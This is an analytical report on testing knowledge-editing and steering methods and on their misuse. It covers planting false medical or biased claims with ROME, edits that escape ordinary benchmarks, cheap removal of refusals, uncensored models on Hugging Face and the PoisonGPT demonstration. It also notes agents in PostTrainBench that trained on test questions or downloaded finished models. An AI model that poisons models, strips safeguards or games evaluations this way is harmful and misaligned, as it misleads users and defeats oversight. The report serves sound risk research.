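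The team should test every method on the same questions so that it can compare them case by case. Suppose that 90 of the 100 edits pass and that the plain prompt passes on 94 of the same 100 sets of questions. If both pass on 86 sets, the prompt alone passes on 8 and the edit alone on 4. Two equally good methods would split those 12 cases at least this unevenly about 39% of the time, so this result would not show that the prompt is better.

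These checks cover only changes that somebody thought of. To look for others, the team could run Pope and colleagues' search for unexpected side effects on ten edits drawn at random. This would cost about $20 in fees per edited model, or about $200 in total. The search uses one set of replies to propose differences and another to test them. The team should keep all the replies to a prompt in the same set, as Pope and colleagues do, because otherwise nearly identical replies could end up in both sets and make a chance difference look confirmed.

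### How many edits are enough

Suppose that 90 edits out of 100 pass. The Wilson interval is a standard way to estimate the range of true success rates that fit such a result. For a success rate *p* in *n* edits, its limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.9 and n = 100, they are about 83% and 94%. The shop can say that the method usually works. It can't say that the method works at least 95% of the time.

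To support that stronger claim, the team needs 59 successes in 59 edits. If the true success rate were only 95%, the probability of 59 straight successes would be 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048, just under the 0.05 cutoff. For 58, it would be 0.051, slightly too high. One failure raises the number of edits needed to 93, and two raise it to 124. The team has to fix the number in advance, because if it keeps testing until it gets a long enough run of successes, it will eventually get one by chance.

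By the same reasoning, a demonstration that succeeds in all five cases is compatible with a true success rate as low as 55% (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). This calculation applies only if nobody selected the cases.

A study should also report the share of edits that pass every check, because the pass rates for individual checks don't determine it. Suppose 95% of edits pass each of the ten checks in the table. If the checks were independent, only about 60% of edits would pass all ten (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), and raising that to 95% would require a pass rate of about 99.5% on each check. Real checks are not independent, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 50%, if no edit fails more than one check, to 95%, if the same edits fail every check.

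Some good edits will fail by chance. An edit that makes the model answer 90% of all billing questions in two sentences has only a 68% chance of getting at least 18 out of 20 right. If the rate is 95%, the chance is 92%. Using more prompts per edit would make each edit's result more reliable, but it wouldn't make up for testing too few edits.

### How existing benchmarks compare

KnowEdit comes closest to covering several kinds of edit. *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) assembled it from six datasets with 5,653 test cases in total. Four cover factual edits, including recent facts and errors in biographies. ConvSent tests edits to the opinion a model expresses on a topic, such as bananas. Sanitation tests edits that make a model answer "I don't know" when asked for particular private details.

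On Llama 2, FT-M succeeded in almost 100% of the factual cases but only 46.1% of the opinion cases. The best method for opinions, SERAC, reached 62.75%. ConvSent counts a reply as a success only if it has the right sentiment and is on topic, a sensible rule that would catch much broken text. On Sanitation, ROME gave the intended "I don't know" 85% of the time but left only about half of the other answers unchanged. With 80 test cases, the 95% interval for that 85% is about 76% to 91%.

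The factual scores should be read with some caution. The study describes its answers as freely generated, but it used EasyEdit to run the experiments. According to Yang and colleagues, EasyEdit evaluated edits with teacher forcing until their work in 2025. The study also updated its results after improving the settings for one method and correcting code errors in two others. The corrections were right to make, but improving one method's settings after seeing its scores can give it an advantage over the rest.

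| Benchmark | What the edits change | Parts of the design it includes | Parts it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| KnowEdit | Mostly facts, some opinions and private details | Paraphrases, consequences and near misses for facts, and a plain-prompt method | Longer conversations and rules that cover many topics |
| SafeEdit | Refusals of harmful requests | Many separate edits, whole replies, new questions and new attack texts | Broken text in the safety score, and harmless questions that sound dangerous |
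| QAEdit | Facts that the model got wrong | Thousands of separate edits, free answers and natural stopping | Consequences, near misses, longer conversations and a plain prompt |
| AxBench | Concepts that appear in the model's text | Comparisons with a plain prompt and with fine-tuning | Edits from one example, and cases where the change should not appear |

Researchers could build most of a good test of factual edits by scoring KnowEdit's questions the way QAEdit does. Testing a rule like the shop's would still require new prompts, mainly for the near misses and the longer conversations.

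Older papers on editing methods met even fewer of these requirements. A review by He and colleagues covered the experiments that introduced 12 methods. Researchers had let the model write its own answers for only one method and had tested portability for only two.

### Larger models, reasoning models and agents

Most of the evidence on single-example edits comes from open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion weights. Evidence on how model size affects steering is mixed. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) found that steering refusals had less effect in larger models, but it fitted its curve to just three models. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found that steering worked for more concepts in larger models of the Pythia family. Of 23 concepts, 5 responded in a model with 160 million weights and 9 in one with 6.9 billion,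 with little gain above 2.8 billion. Both findings could be right, since the smallest Llama 2 model is about as large as the largest of these Pythia models.

*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* included models with 13 and 14 billion weights in its tests of factual edits, and SCR did better than every method that changes weights in all the conditions tested. LocFT-BF's results on a model with 72 billion weights show that a large model can hold many edits. So there is little reason to think that size alone will make the weaker methods work or the better ones fail.

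Reasoning before answering seems to matter more. The same study tested single edits on an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output. On the original question, AlphaEdit worked 43% of the time, ROME 36% and SCR 85%. The software cut off each output at 1,024 tokens, so some edits may have failed only because the model hadn't reached its answer by then, but SCR was tested under the same limit.

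After many edits to the same model, AlphaEdit's reliability was 46% on this reasoning model and 69.5% on the ordinary Llama 3.1. The reasoning model's reliability and generalisation scores are all whole percentages, which suggests that it received only 100 edits, while the ordinary model received the full test set. If so, the reasoning model did worse on an easier task. In the study's case analysis, an edited model could produce the right next word and then reason its way back to the old fact, or invent an explanation to keep its argument consistent. Gao and colleagues saw a similar reversal in a larger model, Qwen3-32B, so the problem doesn't seem to be limited to small models.

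A test for reasoning models should therefore check the reasoning as well as the answer. *CRANE* (2026), which studies models that reason about both images and text, argues that the usual scores miss failures because they don't cover the reasoning, and it uses a language model to judge the whole chain of reasoning. In the billing test, the reasoning can be any length, and only the reply has to fit into two sentences. But if the model repeatedly concludes in its reasoning that the customer deserves a fuller explanation, the edit may not hold when the questions get harder.

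Agents, which carry out tasks in many steps using other software, need checks that none of the four benchmarks includes. If an edited agent behaves correctly 99% of the time at each step, and the steps are independent, it gets through 50 steps without an error only about 61% of the time. It could complete the task more often than that, because it may correct some of its mistakes. An agent that handles refunds also creates new near misses, because it may have to fill in a form or write a detailed note to the accounts department, and a rule meant for replies to customers could shorten those too. The team would also have to check that the refund arrived, because a correct two-sentence reply doesn't show that it did.

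## Experiments that use edits to cause harm

A method that can correct a model's answers can also make them wrong. Most tests of factual edits already insert falsehoods, because they use CounterFact, a dataset of false statements, but few of those would hurt anyone. Researchers who study misuse choose false or prejudiced claims and measure how often an edit plants them, how far they spread and whether ordinary tests reveal the change. Researchers have also used edits to weaken refusals and to plant hidden triggers for bad behaviour.

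### Everyday and specialist falsehoods

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, built a dataset called EditAttack, which they first described in 2024. It has 868 false claims that contradict common sense, 100 specialist claims from five sciences, and 127 biased statements about gender, race, religion, sexual orientation or disability. The experiments used 100 of the claims that contradict common sense and all of the specialist claims and biased statements.

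The researchers edited five models, each with seven or eight billion weights. They compared ROME with fine-tuning a single layer and with stating the claim in the prompt. The table shows how often the models gave the false answer, averaged over the five models. Before editing, they gave the false answer to at most 5% of the standard questions.

| Method | Kind of claim | Standard question | Reworded question | Another name for the subject |
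|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Common-sense | 73.6% | 48.6% | 50.4% |
| ROME | Specialist | 65.2% | 47.6% | 15.6% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | Common-sense | 60.2% | 44.6% | 48.6% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | Specialist | 50.6% | 36.6% | 31.6% |
| Claim in the prompt | Common-sense | 92.2% | 76.8% | 84.8% |
| Claim in the prompt | Specialist | 88.6% | 82.8% | 53.4% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that common-sense falsehoods are easier to plant than specialist ones. That is clearly true of ROME on Llama 3, where the success rates on standard questions were 90% for common-sense claims and 52% for specialist claims. But specialist claims had the higher rate on standard questions in 6 of the 15 combinations of method and model. Common-sense claims had the higher rate in all 15 only when the question used another name for the subject. Some of the specialist questions replaced a technical term with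 a description broad enough to fit other things, so the wording may explain part of that gap.

A lower success rate for specialist claims doesn't make them less dangerous, because fewer readers could recognise them as false. Medical claims are an obvious example. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) used a rank-one method like ROME to plant 1,025 false biomedical facts in small open-weight models, including one specialised in medicine. The edits made the false completion more probable and the correct one less probable, even when the prompts were reworded.

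Llama 3 changed 36.0% of its answers to questions from the US medical licensing exam after edits inserted falsehoods related to those questions. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the new answers were wrong, or how often a harmless edit changes an answer.

### One biased sentence

Edits succeeded more often at inserting biased statements than false claims. After ROME edits, the five models in Chen and colleagues' study gave the biased answer to 88–96% of the standard questions about gender and 81–100% of those about race. Some models often gave biased answers even before editing. The unedited Alpaca model, for example, did so on 76% of the gender questions.

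The more surprising result came from questions the edit didn't cover. The researchers edited one gender-biased sentence into Llama 3 and tested the model on questions about five kinds of group. They repeated this with five different sentences and averaged the results.

| Questions about | Unedited | ROME | Fine-tuning one layer | Sentence in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 63.8% | 86.4% | 82.4% | 63.2% |
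| Race | 29.6% | 51.1% | 54.1% | 29.6% |
| Religion | 68.0% | 76.0% | 79.2% | 68.0% |
| Sexual orientation | 59.9% | 76.0% | 72.0% | 64.0% |
| Disability | 78.7% | 77.6% | 78.4% | 77.6% |

Chen and colleagues call this a catastrophic effect on fairness, but their bias score may not measure prejudice. Each question describes two people and asks which one has some trait, without giving enough information to tell, so the right reply is that nobody can know. GPT-4 marked any other reply as biased, including replies that went against the stereotype, and it would have marked garbled text the same way.

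Each of these edits replaces "unknown" with a definite answer, so the bias score would rise even if the model had learned only to stop answering "unknown". A useful control would be an edit that gives a definite answer to an unanswerable but harmless question, such as which of two strangers owns a red car. If that edit raised the bias score just as much, the content of the biased sentence would not be the cause.

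The effect also depended heavily on the sentence. In the longer version of their paper, Chen and colleagues report that the standard deviation across the five sentences for race was 11.6 points for ROME and 21.8 for fine-tuning. Sentences biased against disabled people even lowered ROME's score on disability questions, from 78.7% to 72.0%. Still, a model that guesses at people's traits when it used to decline to answer is worse for its users, whatever the reason for the change.

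### Whether ordinary tests reveal the edit

A single harmful edit hardly changed Llama 3's general test scores. After ROME edits that planted false claims, its score on yes-or-no knowledge questions fell from 62.40% to 61.12%, on open questions from 35.81% to 35.24%, and on drawing inferences from 85.00% to 84.96%. Edits that corrected real mistakes lowered the yes-or-no score slightly more, to 59.92%, so these scores can't be used to tell a malicious edit from a helpful one. The mathematics score stayed at about 99.6%, but that test is probably uninformative because the score is improbably high for a model of this size that may reply only with a number.

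The paper's bias results weaken its claim that such edits are stealthy. If one sentence raises the race score by more than 20 points, anyone who runs a bias test before and after the edit will notice. The false claims are a better example of a hidden change. Han and colleagues likewise found that perplexity stayed the same after their medical edits.

### False facts in a chain of reasoning

A benchmark from May 2026 combines EditAttack with other collections to test what harmful edits do to reasoning. It covers misinformation, bias and safety violations, with the safety violations drawn from the moral dilemmas described earlier. For multi-step questions, the benchmark measures whether the model recalls the planted fact, how many of the steps it gets right, and whether its final answer follows from the planted fact.

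The table gives the first and last of these measures for three models. Each pair of figures measures the final answers before and after the edit.

| Method | Llama 3 8B: fact recalled | Final answer | Mistral 7B: fact recalled | Final answer | Qwen2.5 7B: fact recalled | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 100% | 15.6 → 21.0% | 86.1% | 21.5 → 24.3% | 98.9% | 16.7 → 18.3% |
| MEMIT | 92.0% | 15.0 → 16.1% | 85.6% | 20.3 → 21.5% | 99.7% | 15.3 → 16.1% |
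| IKE | 55.9% | 13.8 → 30.1% | 58.3% | 17.6 → 33.8% | 66.2% | 16.7 → 46.5% |
| WISE | 100% | 13.3 → 47.9% | 97.3% | 22.3 → 25.7% | 99.6% | 12.5 → 38.1% |

ROME and MEMIT planted the fact almost every time but moved the final answer by about 5 points at most. Even these figures overstate success, because a question counts as answered if the model gets any one of several wordings right. With three wordings and an independent 10% chance on each, a model would score 27% (1 − 0.9³). The small effect on final answers frustrates honest users of these methods, but it also limits the damage from a false fact.

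The prompt-based method IKE did better, and methods that look up planted facts in an outside store did better still. The best of these reached 69.5% on GPT-4 and 70.1% on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The benchmark paper takes these results as evidence that stronger models can be more vulnerable. But a good assistant should be able to reason from the information it receives, and the same ability would let it use a true correction. These larger models also kept their original weights, so the result doesn't show that weight edits would work on them.

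The multi-step questions come entirely from MQuAKE, so they test false and updated facts but not bias. Some of the "misinformation" is true, because one part of MQuAKE contains real changes in the world. After ROME edits, Llama 3's final answers were right for 45.6% of the questions in that part, compared with 21.0% for invented facts. Plausible claims may be easier to plant, as the authors suggest, but the model could also have learned about some of the real changes in training.

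The benchmark's results for biased edits to Llama 3 are almost certainly the same measurements as Chen and colleagues', since all the averages and standard deviations match to the last decimal place. They therefore don't count as a second confirmation that general abilities survive harmful edits.

### How strictly the studies scored success

Teacher forcing and cut-off answers had inflated the scores for ordinary factual edits, and they may also have inflated the scores for harmful ones. Chen and colleagues largely avoided this problem by having models write their own answers and GPT-4 judge whether each one matched the planted claim. ROME's scores of 45–90% on common-sense claims are also close to the 56–88% that Yang and colleagues found for harmless edits when models wrote freely. But Chen and colleagues told their models to reply with a word or short phrase. Chatbots usually answer in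 a paragraph, and an edited model might state the false claim and then qualify or contradict it.

The May 2026 benchmark is harder to trust on this point. It runs on EasyEdit, which offers both lenient and realistic scoring, and it gives WISE a score of 97–100% for recall of planted facts. In Yang and colleagues' realistic tests, WISE scored between 2% and 52%, depending on the model and the questions. The near-perfect scores therefore seem to result from lenient scoring.

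Han and colleagues measured success partly by the share of matching tokens, as the older factual tests did. They also had the models write freely and used a smaller language model, trained on biomedical writing, to measure how similar the text was to the false statement. Similarity rose after the edits, but a sentence that denies a claim can look very similar to one that asserts it, because nearly all the words are the same.

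Even when an edited model is correctly scored as giving a false answer, it may not hold a false belief. Gu and colleagues raised this doubt about ordinary edits. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) reports a test in which researchers joined each question and its planted answer into a statement and asked the edited model to check it. They took the results as further evidence that edits override what a question means. Such an edit could still mislead someone who asks the expected question, but it would be less useful for making a model argue consistently for a falsehood.

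### Compared with prompting and fine-tuning

Researchers can tell what editing adds only by comparing it with easier ways of making a model say the same thing. In the EditAttack experiments, putting the false claim in the prompt worked better than ROME on standard questions for every model except Llama 3. But a weight edit stays in the model when it is shared, which is an advantage for an attacker. For another comparison, *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models in Medicine* used prompts and fine-tuning, without any specialised editor, to make models recommend unsuitable drugs and scans.

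The fine-tuning comparisons in the editing studies are less informative. Han and colleagues found that their method beat fine-tuning on every measure, but they fine-tuned selected layers on the same false statements they used for the edits. Someone fine-tuning a model to insert false statements could write hundreds of varied examples.

The same problem affects an experiment on groups of models. *Flooding Spread of Manipulated Knowledge in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Communities* (Ju, Wang and colleagues, 2024) simulated chats among five AI agents, one of which had been edited with ROME to give a false fact. After three rounds, the four unedited agents gave the false answer 19–47% of the time, depending on the model and the facts. For deliberately toxic claims, the rate was 7–16%. Planting the ordinary false facts by fine-tuning instead of ROME gave a rate of 4–20%.

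But the fine-tuned agents had barely learned the facts, so they had little to pass on. They themselves gave the false answer in the chat only 4–40% of the time. The ROME edits were not very stable either. One edited agent gave the false answer 98.6% of the time when questioned alone but only 54.4% after talking to the others.

Ju and colleagues also told an unedited model the false answer, and it repeated that answer 48–96% of the time, more often than the agents in the chats did. The tests aren't equivalent, because the chats included other agents that started out with the correct answer. Still, much of the risk comes from how readily these models repeat false information in their input, and an attacker doesn't need an editing tool to exploit that.

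### From a false answer to harm

These experiments show that one edit to a small open-weight model can plant a false answer that the model still gives when the question is reworded in some ways. The edit leaves the model's scores on common tests almost unchanged.

These experiments don't show how often people use edits to cause harm, or how much harm results. Chen and colleagues write that they expect people may already have exploited these methods, but a laboratory test can't support or refute that. The experiments also didn't test whether readers believed the outputs. Automatic graders marked most of the answers, and the other agents in Ju and colleagues' chats were also models. A doctor checked 50 of Han and colleagues' test items and found 47 consistent with the intended false statement, but this shows only that the items were well made.

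Suppose 10,000 people use an edited model and one in 500 of them, or 20 people, asks about the falsified subject. If the edit works on half of their wordings, roughly ROME's average for reworded questions, 10 of them see the false answer. Some will doubt it or look elsewhere, and others may have no decision that depends on it. The experiments estimate only how often the edit works on reworded questions. A trial in which people use an edited model for a realistic task could measure how many believe the false answer and act on it. Finding out how many people are exposed would require examining the models people download.

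## What easy tools add to the risk of misuse

Xu and colleagues advise users to let AI safety measures guide any steering with EasyEdit2. They cite *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML in which Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue at length that editing tools are dangerous. Youssef and colleagues argue that editing suits malicious users because it is accessible and effective, needs few resources and is hard to notice. They add that model-sharing sites don't verify how an uploader has changed a model, and that neither the public nor most regulators are looking out for such changes.

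### The case against easy editing

Free editing toolkits come with sample code that people with little programming experience can adapt. To show that editing takes few resources, Youssef and colleagues list how many examples each method needs to change one fact: one for ROME, MEMIT and MEND, 33 for IKE, hundreds for LoRA and other parameter-efficient fine-tuning methods, and thousands for full fine-tuning. Ten edits to a Llama model with seven billion parameters take less than 7 seconds with MEND and almost 170 seconds with MEMIT.

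The time for MEND excludes training its helper networks. If that training takes a full day, MEND becomes faster overall than MEMIT only after about 5,300 edits (86,400 seconds divided by the 16.3 seconds saved on each), so MEMIT is faster for planting one false fact. The number of examples listed for fine-tuning is also too high for a fair comparison, because FT-M and Zhang and colleagues' repair of refusals are both forms of fine-tuning that need only one example.

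Later tests of model editing found lower success rates than those cited as evidence that it is effective. Youssef and colleagues cite ROME's scores on GPT-2 XL, 99.8% on the edited question and 88.1% on rewordings. When Yang and colleagues let Llama 2 write its answers freely, ROME succeeded only 58.5% of the time.

Newer editors may make the claim more accurate than it was in 2025. In *DynEdit*, Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested edits meant to make a model produce a long passage, and scored the overlap between the model's answer and that passage from 0 to 100. On Llama 3 8B, ROME scored 23.6, barely more than the unedited model's 20.1, while methods designed for long answers scored between 78 and 99.5. But no method scored above 47 on reworded questions from CounterFact.

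ROME changes at most 1% of a model's weights and doesn't slow the model down, so a user has little reason to suspect an edit. Youssef and colleagues also point out that people who notice a false answer will probably take it for an ordinary AI mistake. In their example, someone uploads a model to a sharing site and advertises it as better at summarising news. It may well be better, but it could also contain an edit that favours one political view, and the site doesn't check whether the advertised training accounts for every change.

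They rate four groups by how exposed they are to such an attack.

| Group | Technical skill | Resources | Vulnerability | Likelihood of attack | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers who create models | Advanced | Abundant | Low | High | High |
| People who fine-tune models for a field | Proficient | Sufficient | Low | High | Medium |
| Direct users of open-weight models | Basic | Limited | Medium | High | Medium |
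| Indirect users, who read what others generate | Low | Scarce | High | High | Medium |

These ratings are the authors' judgements. The likelihood of attack is "high" in every row, so that column can't help anyone decide whom to protect first. The table also describes possible victims but doesn't show how many more people would become attackers because a tool is easy to use.

### Objections and replies

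Youssef and colleagues answer three objections. One is that editing ruins models, since a single ROME edit can make a model collapse and a long series of edits usually does. They reply that researchers have found simple repairs and that most of the damage comes from one family of methods. Corrected code does prevent the collapse after a single edit. They understate the damage from other methods, since 1,000 edits with a cautious form of fine-tuning also did damage in Anand's tests, but an attacker may need only one edit.

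Another objection is that most people use proprietary chatbots, whose weights outsiders can't edit. Youssef and colleagues reply that journalists and organisations with sensitive data often prefer models they can run themselves, and can pass false output to a large audience. Their reply is stronger now that open-weight models have improved. Youssef and colleagues also warn that an employee could edit a proprietary model, but someone with that access probably doesn't need a beginner's toolkit.

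The last objection is that editing creates no new risk because unedited models already produce bias and misinformation. The reply is that an edit can be more targeted and may escape tests that look for broad patterns. This is a good answer if the comparison is between edited and unedited models, but it doesn't address what an attacker could do without an editing tool, which is what marginal risk depends on.

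### What changes when editing becomes easy

An easy tool lets more people edit models and shortens each attempt. It also lets people make changes whose side effects they don't understand.

People who don't understand model editing can cause harm without intending to. Suppose a volunteer at a local museum corrects three dates in a small model and checks that it gives the right ones. The volunteer then shares the model with other museums, unaware that it now gives wrong dates for other events in the same town. The toolkit doesn't require anyone to check for such errors, and a person who has never heard of locality won't think to test it. If a tool makes editing much easier but testing only slightly easier, the number of untested models will grow.

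Expertise alone doesn't determine how carefully someone makes or tests edits like these, so the effect of ease on understanding needs to be measured. There is some evidence from steering. In *From Attribution to Action* (2026), eight experts used steering to correct two kinds of mistake in an image-recognition model. All eight succeeded, but only one correctly understood what the control did. Four of the others thought they were adjusting the model's weights.

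### Why retrying helps some users more than others

Suppose that an edit works 40% of the time, roughly the average in Yang and colleagues' test. A shop that needs five different edits to work, with one attempt at each, has about a 1% chance of success (0.4⁵). Someone who needs only one success and can throw away the failures has a 92% chance in five independent attempts:

1 − (1 − 0.4)⁵ = 1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.92.

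Attempts are independent if a failure doesn't make the next one more likely to fail. Repeating the same edit with the same settings isn't an independent attempt, since the software will probably produce much the same result. Attempts with different settings may not be independent either, because some targets are harder than others. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), which tested seven behaviours on four models, concludes that the usable range of steering depends on the behaviour, the direction, the layer and the model. A person who keeps trying for a behaviour that is hard to produce in a given model may fail every time.

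The average success rate is 40% in every row of this table, but the chance of at least one success differs greatly.

| Success rate for each target | One attempt | Five attempts | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% for every target | 40% | 92% | 99% |
| 60% for half the targets, 20% for the rest | 40% | 83% | 95% |
| 80% for half the targets, 0% for the rest | 40% | 50% | 50% |

The person also has to recognise when an edit has worked. If 40% of edits work, and a quick check passes all of those and 10% of the rest, an edit that passes has an 87% chance of having worked (0.4/0.46).

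Someone who wants a model to answer one forbidden question can check each edit by reading the reply, and stop once one works. The shop can retry too, but it has to run a full set of tests after every attempt. If 5% of edits pass every test, five independent attempts give the shop a 23% chance of finding at least one that passes.

An attacker who wants to hide a false claim in a model that others will use needs the claim to survive rewording and everything else to look normal. These requirements are close to the shop's, so unreliable editing methods obstruct this attacker more than one with the easier task of making a private model stop refusing.

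### Compared with what people can already do

The marginal risk of an editing toolkit depends on the alternatives, and most of them are also easy.

| Route | What the person needs | Whether the change stays in a shared copy |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | A description of the wanted output | No |
| Downloading an altered model | A computer that can run it | Yes |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Examples, some code and a graphics card | Yes |
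| Weight edit with a toolkit | One example, a little code and a large graphics card | Yes |
| Steering vector | A pair of texts and access to the running model | Only if the vector comes with it |
| AI coding agent | A description of the goal, and hardware for the method it uses | Yes, if it changes the weights |

Prompting is the easiest method, and in Chen and colleagues' experiments it usually produced a false claim more often than ROME did. Fine-tuning was already cheap before EasyEdit2 came out. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) describes a team that removed most of the safety training from a model with 70 billion weights for less than $200. In another study, 100 examples and about an hour on a consumer graphics card were enough to make Llama 2 comply with nearly every unsafe request it had refused. A weight edit with EasyEdit may even require more expensive hardware.

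Someone who only wants a model that doesn't refuse can download one. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* tested 20 altered models and found that they complied with 80.0% of unsafe requests on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models. An earlier version of the study reported 74.1% for the altered models.

A toolkit adds much less risk when people can already download an altered model. If 1,000 people want such a model and 100 of them can alter one themselves, a new toolkit might raise that number to 600. But if 95% of the 1,000 could already download a suitable model, only about 25 of the 500 new editors gain anything, so risk rises far less than the sixfold increase in editors suggests. The real number would probably be lower than 25, because a person who can't manage a download is unlikely to manage an edit.

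An attacker who wants a model that states a specific falsehood is unlikely to find one already published. An editing toolkit saves the attacker from writing varied training examples, and may disturb the rest of the model less than careless fine-tuning would. It doesn't help persuade people to use the model, which may be harder.

Convenient editing tools matter less as AI coding agents get better at training models themselves. *PostTrainBench* (2026) gives an agent a small model not yet trained as an assistant, one graphics processor and ten hours, then measures how well the agent can train the model for a particular task. In March 2026 the best agent scored 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the versions trained by the models' developers. By November, *TrainExplorer* (2026) reported 36.23% for OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol and 39.02% for a specialised system of several agents. The models scored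 7.53% before this training, so the two systems had closed about 66% and 72% of the gap.

Planning and running such training takes much more work than writing the dozen lines of code that EasyEdit requires, so these agents could very likely write an editing script, although the benchmark doesn't test this. An agent might refuse an openly harmful request, which a toolkit can't do, but many requests to change a fact or a tone look harmless.

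Using an agent doesn't remove the need to understand the edit either. Some agents in *PostTrainBench* trained on the test questions or downloaded a finished model instead of training one. A beginner who asked an agent for an edit could similarly get a model that passes the obvious check for the wrong reason.

### Benefits for research and repair

Easy tools have also helped researchers find problems with editing. Yang and colleagues relied on EasyEdit to show that scores for editing were inflated and to find single edits that broke a model. Without shared software, such studies would have taken much longer, and differences between groups' code would have made the results harder to compare.

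Easy editing tools could also benefit users substantially. *How model editing could help with the alignment problem* lists privacy, keeping models up to date and removing misinformation among the uses that interest researchers. Its author doubts that editing facts can make a model safe. To erase everything a model knows about poisonous mushrooms, for example, someone would have to find every relevant fact, and a user could still put the information back by pasting in a document. Repairing a behaviour may be more promising. A small company that accidentally weakens a model's refusals by fine-tuning it would benefit from a simple tool for the one-refusal repair.

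Even models that never refuse have legitimate uses. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a report by the US broadcaster NPR, mentions cybersecurity research and police simulations of possible attacks. The developer of one tool for removing refusals told NPR that a few large companies shouldn't decide what AI may say. This argument supports broad access, but it doesn't show that a particular tool does more good than harm.

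### What people have done with these tools

Toolkit statistics are weak evidence of use. EasyEdit had 2,723 stars and 344 forks on the code-sharing site GitHub in February 2026, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms. By June it had 2,849 stars and 373 forks, according to OpenTrain, a site that tracks research code. A star is a bookmark and a fork is a copy of the code, so neither shows that someone edited a model. The people who star research software are also probably not typical beginners.

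Altered models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, provide better evidence about the effect of easier tools. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) identified 3,471 original models, published between January 2024 and early March 2026, whose makers had deliberately weakened the models' refusals. In late 2025 a new tool reduced the work to one step. Over the next four and a half months, makers published about 338 such models a month, up from about 89. The number of known makers rose from roughly 640 to at least 1,055, with new ones appearing about three times as fast as before.

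The tool probably caused much of this increase, but not all of it. It accounted for about 54% of new altered models in early 2026, and people apparently made the remaining models, roughly 155 a month, in other ways. That is well above the earlier average of 89, so production was probably rising anyway. Some makers don't say what they used, so the tool's true share may be larger. The tool's users were also more likely to publish more than one model. About 49% published only one, compared with 69–75% of those who used fine-tuning.

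These models illustrate what can happen when a tool is easy to use, but they aren't evidence about single-example edits. Their makers wanted to remove refusals in general and used a tool built for that purpose. A toolkit for correcting facts might attract far fewer people.

A rise in the number of altered models doesn't necessarily mean more harm. 10a Labs also counted the GitHub applications that used such models. The count rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. Growth sped up in mid-2025, months before the one-step tool appeared, and coincided with improvements in software for downloading and running models. Easy access to finished models may therefore matter more than easy editing. A language model classified a quarter of the 1,643 applications as explicitly malicious, but nobody checked its classifications by hand.

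Other counts of altered models differ because researchers search in different ways. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found 11,598 altered models among more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face, with an average of 15,461 downloads each. The most downloaded, with 20 million, was Mistral-7B-v0.1, which has the same name as the developer's original release, so the count seems to include unaltered models. Download counts also overstate the number of users, since one person may download the same model many times.

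How people use these models is harder to observe because the models run on private computers. WYSU reports a few anecdotes, including a claim in an extremist chat room that someone had used an "uncensored" AI to research an attack. The claim is worrying, but it doesn't show that the model gave useful help or that the person couldn't have found the information elsewhere.

The best-known case involving a single factual edit is *PoisonGPT*, a 2023 demonstration in which Huynh and Hardouin used ROME to make GPT-J name Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the moon. They then uploaded the model to Hugging Face under a name that resembled its real developer's. The edited model's accuracy on a test about toxic language differed from the original's by only 0.1 percentage points. Such a test would not be expected to detect a false claim about the moon landing, so the result is weak support for their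 conclusion that benchmarks can hardly detect this kind of edit.

People downloaded the model more than 40 times before Hugging Face disabled it, according to Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023). Huynh told Vice that most of the people who downloaded it probably knew about the edit and that real use was unlikely. The model's page had warned that the model was for research and didn't come from the real developer, but hadn't mentioned the false fact. Huynh's company was promoting a product for verifying where models come from. The case shows that someone could publish an edited model on the site, but gives no sign that the model misled anyone. A limited search found no documented attack that used a single-example edit to cause real harm.

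### Trials with users

The same search found no trial in which non-experts edited a model's weights. In two small studies, people steered a model with controls that researchers or software had prepared. In *Steerable Chatbots* (Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues, 2025), 14 people used a chatbot for everyday planning, such as choosing a restaurant. The results suggested that steering could match people's preferences better than prompting alone, but participants disagreed about how much control they wanted.

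In *DimSteer*, Mallavarapu and Gu (2026) asked 16 people to revise short texts, once by writing prompts and once by moving sliders that steered the model. The software found one to three ways the model's drafts varied, such as formality, and made a slider for each. People took an average of 5.7 minutes per text with prompts and 3.2 with sliders, even though they typically made more changes with the sliders. Each change took roughly 1.6 minutes with prompts and 0.7 with sliders, which supports the idea that easy controls make retrying faster. Participants rated their success about equally with both.

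The participants were less sure that a slider changed only what its label described. Their median rating was 4.5 out of 7, not reliably above the neutral point of 4. All 16 had written prompts before, and 13 used AI for writing every day. They also had a view that highlighted every change to the text, but someone who edits a model's weights has no such view of the thousands of answers the model might give later.

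A randomised trial could measure what an editing toolkit adds. Researchers would recruit adults who use chatbots but have never trained or edited a model, and give them all an open-weight model, suitable hardware and ordinary web access for a day. They would also give an editing toolkit to half the participants, chosen at random, and a coding agent to a random half of each group. Comparing the four resulting groups would show how much the toolkit helps, and whether it still helps people who have an agent.

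The tasks can resemble misuse without being harmful. Participants might plant a false fact about an invented country, or restore answers about gardening in a model that the researchers had trained to refuse such questions. For the second task, the researchers could also publish a model that already answers them and count how many participants download it instead of making an edit. A legitimate task, such as the two-sentence rule for billing questions, would show whether the toolkit helps well-meaning users as much as it helps people attempting misuse.

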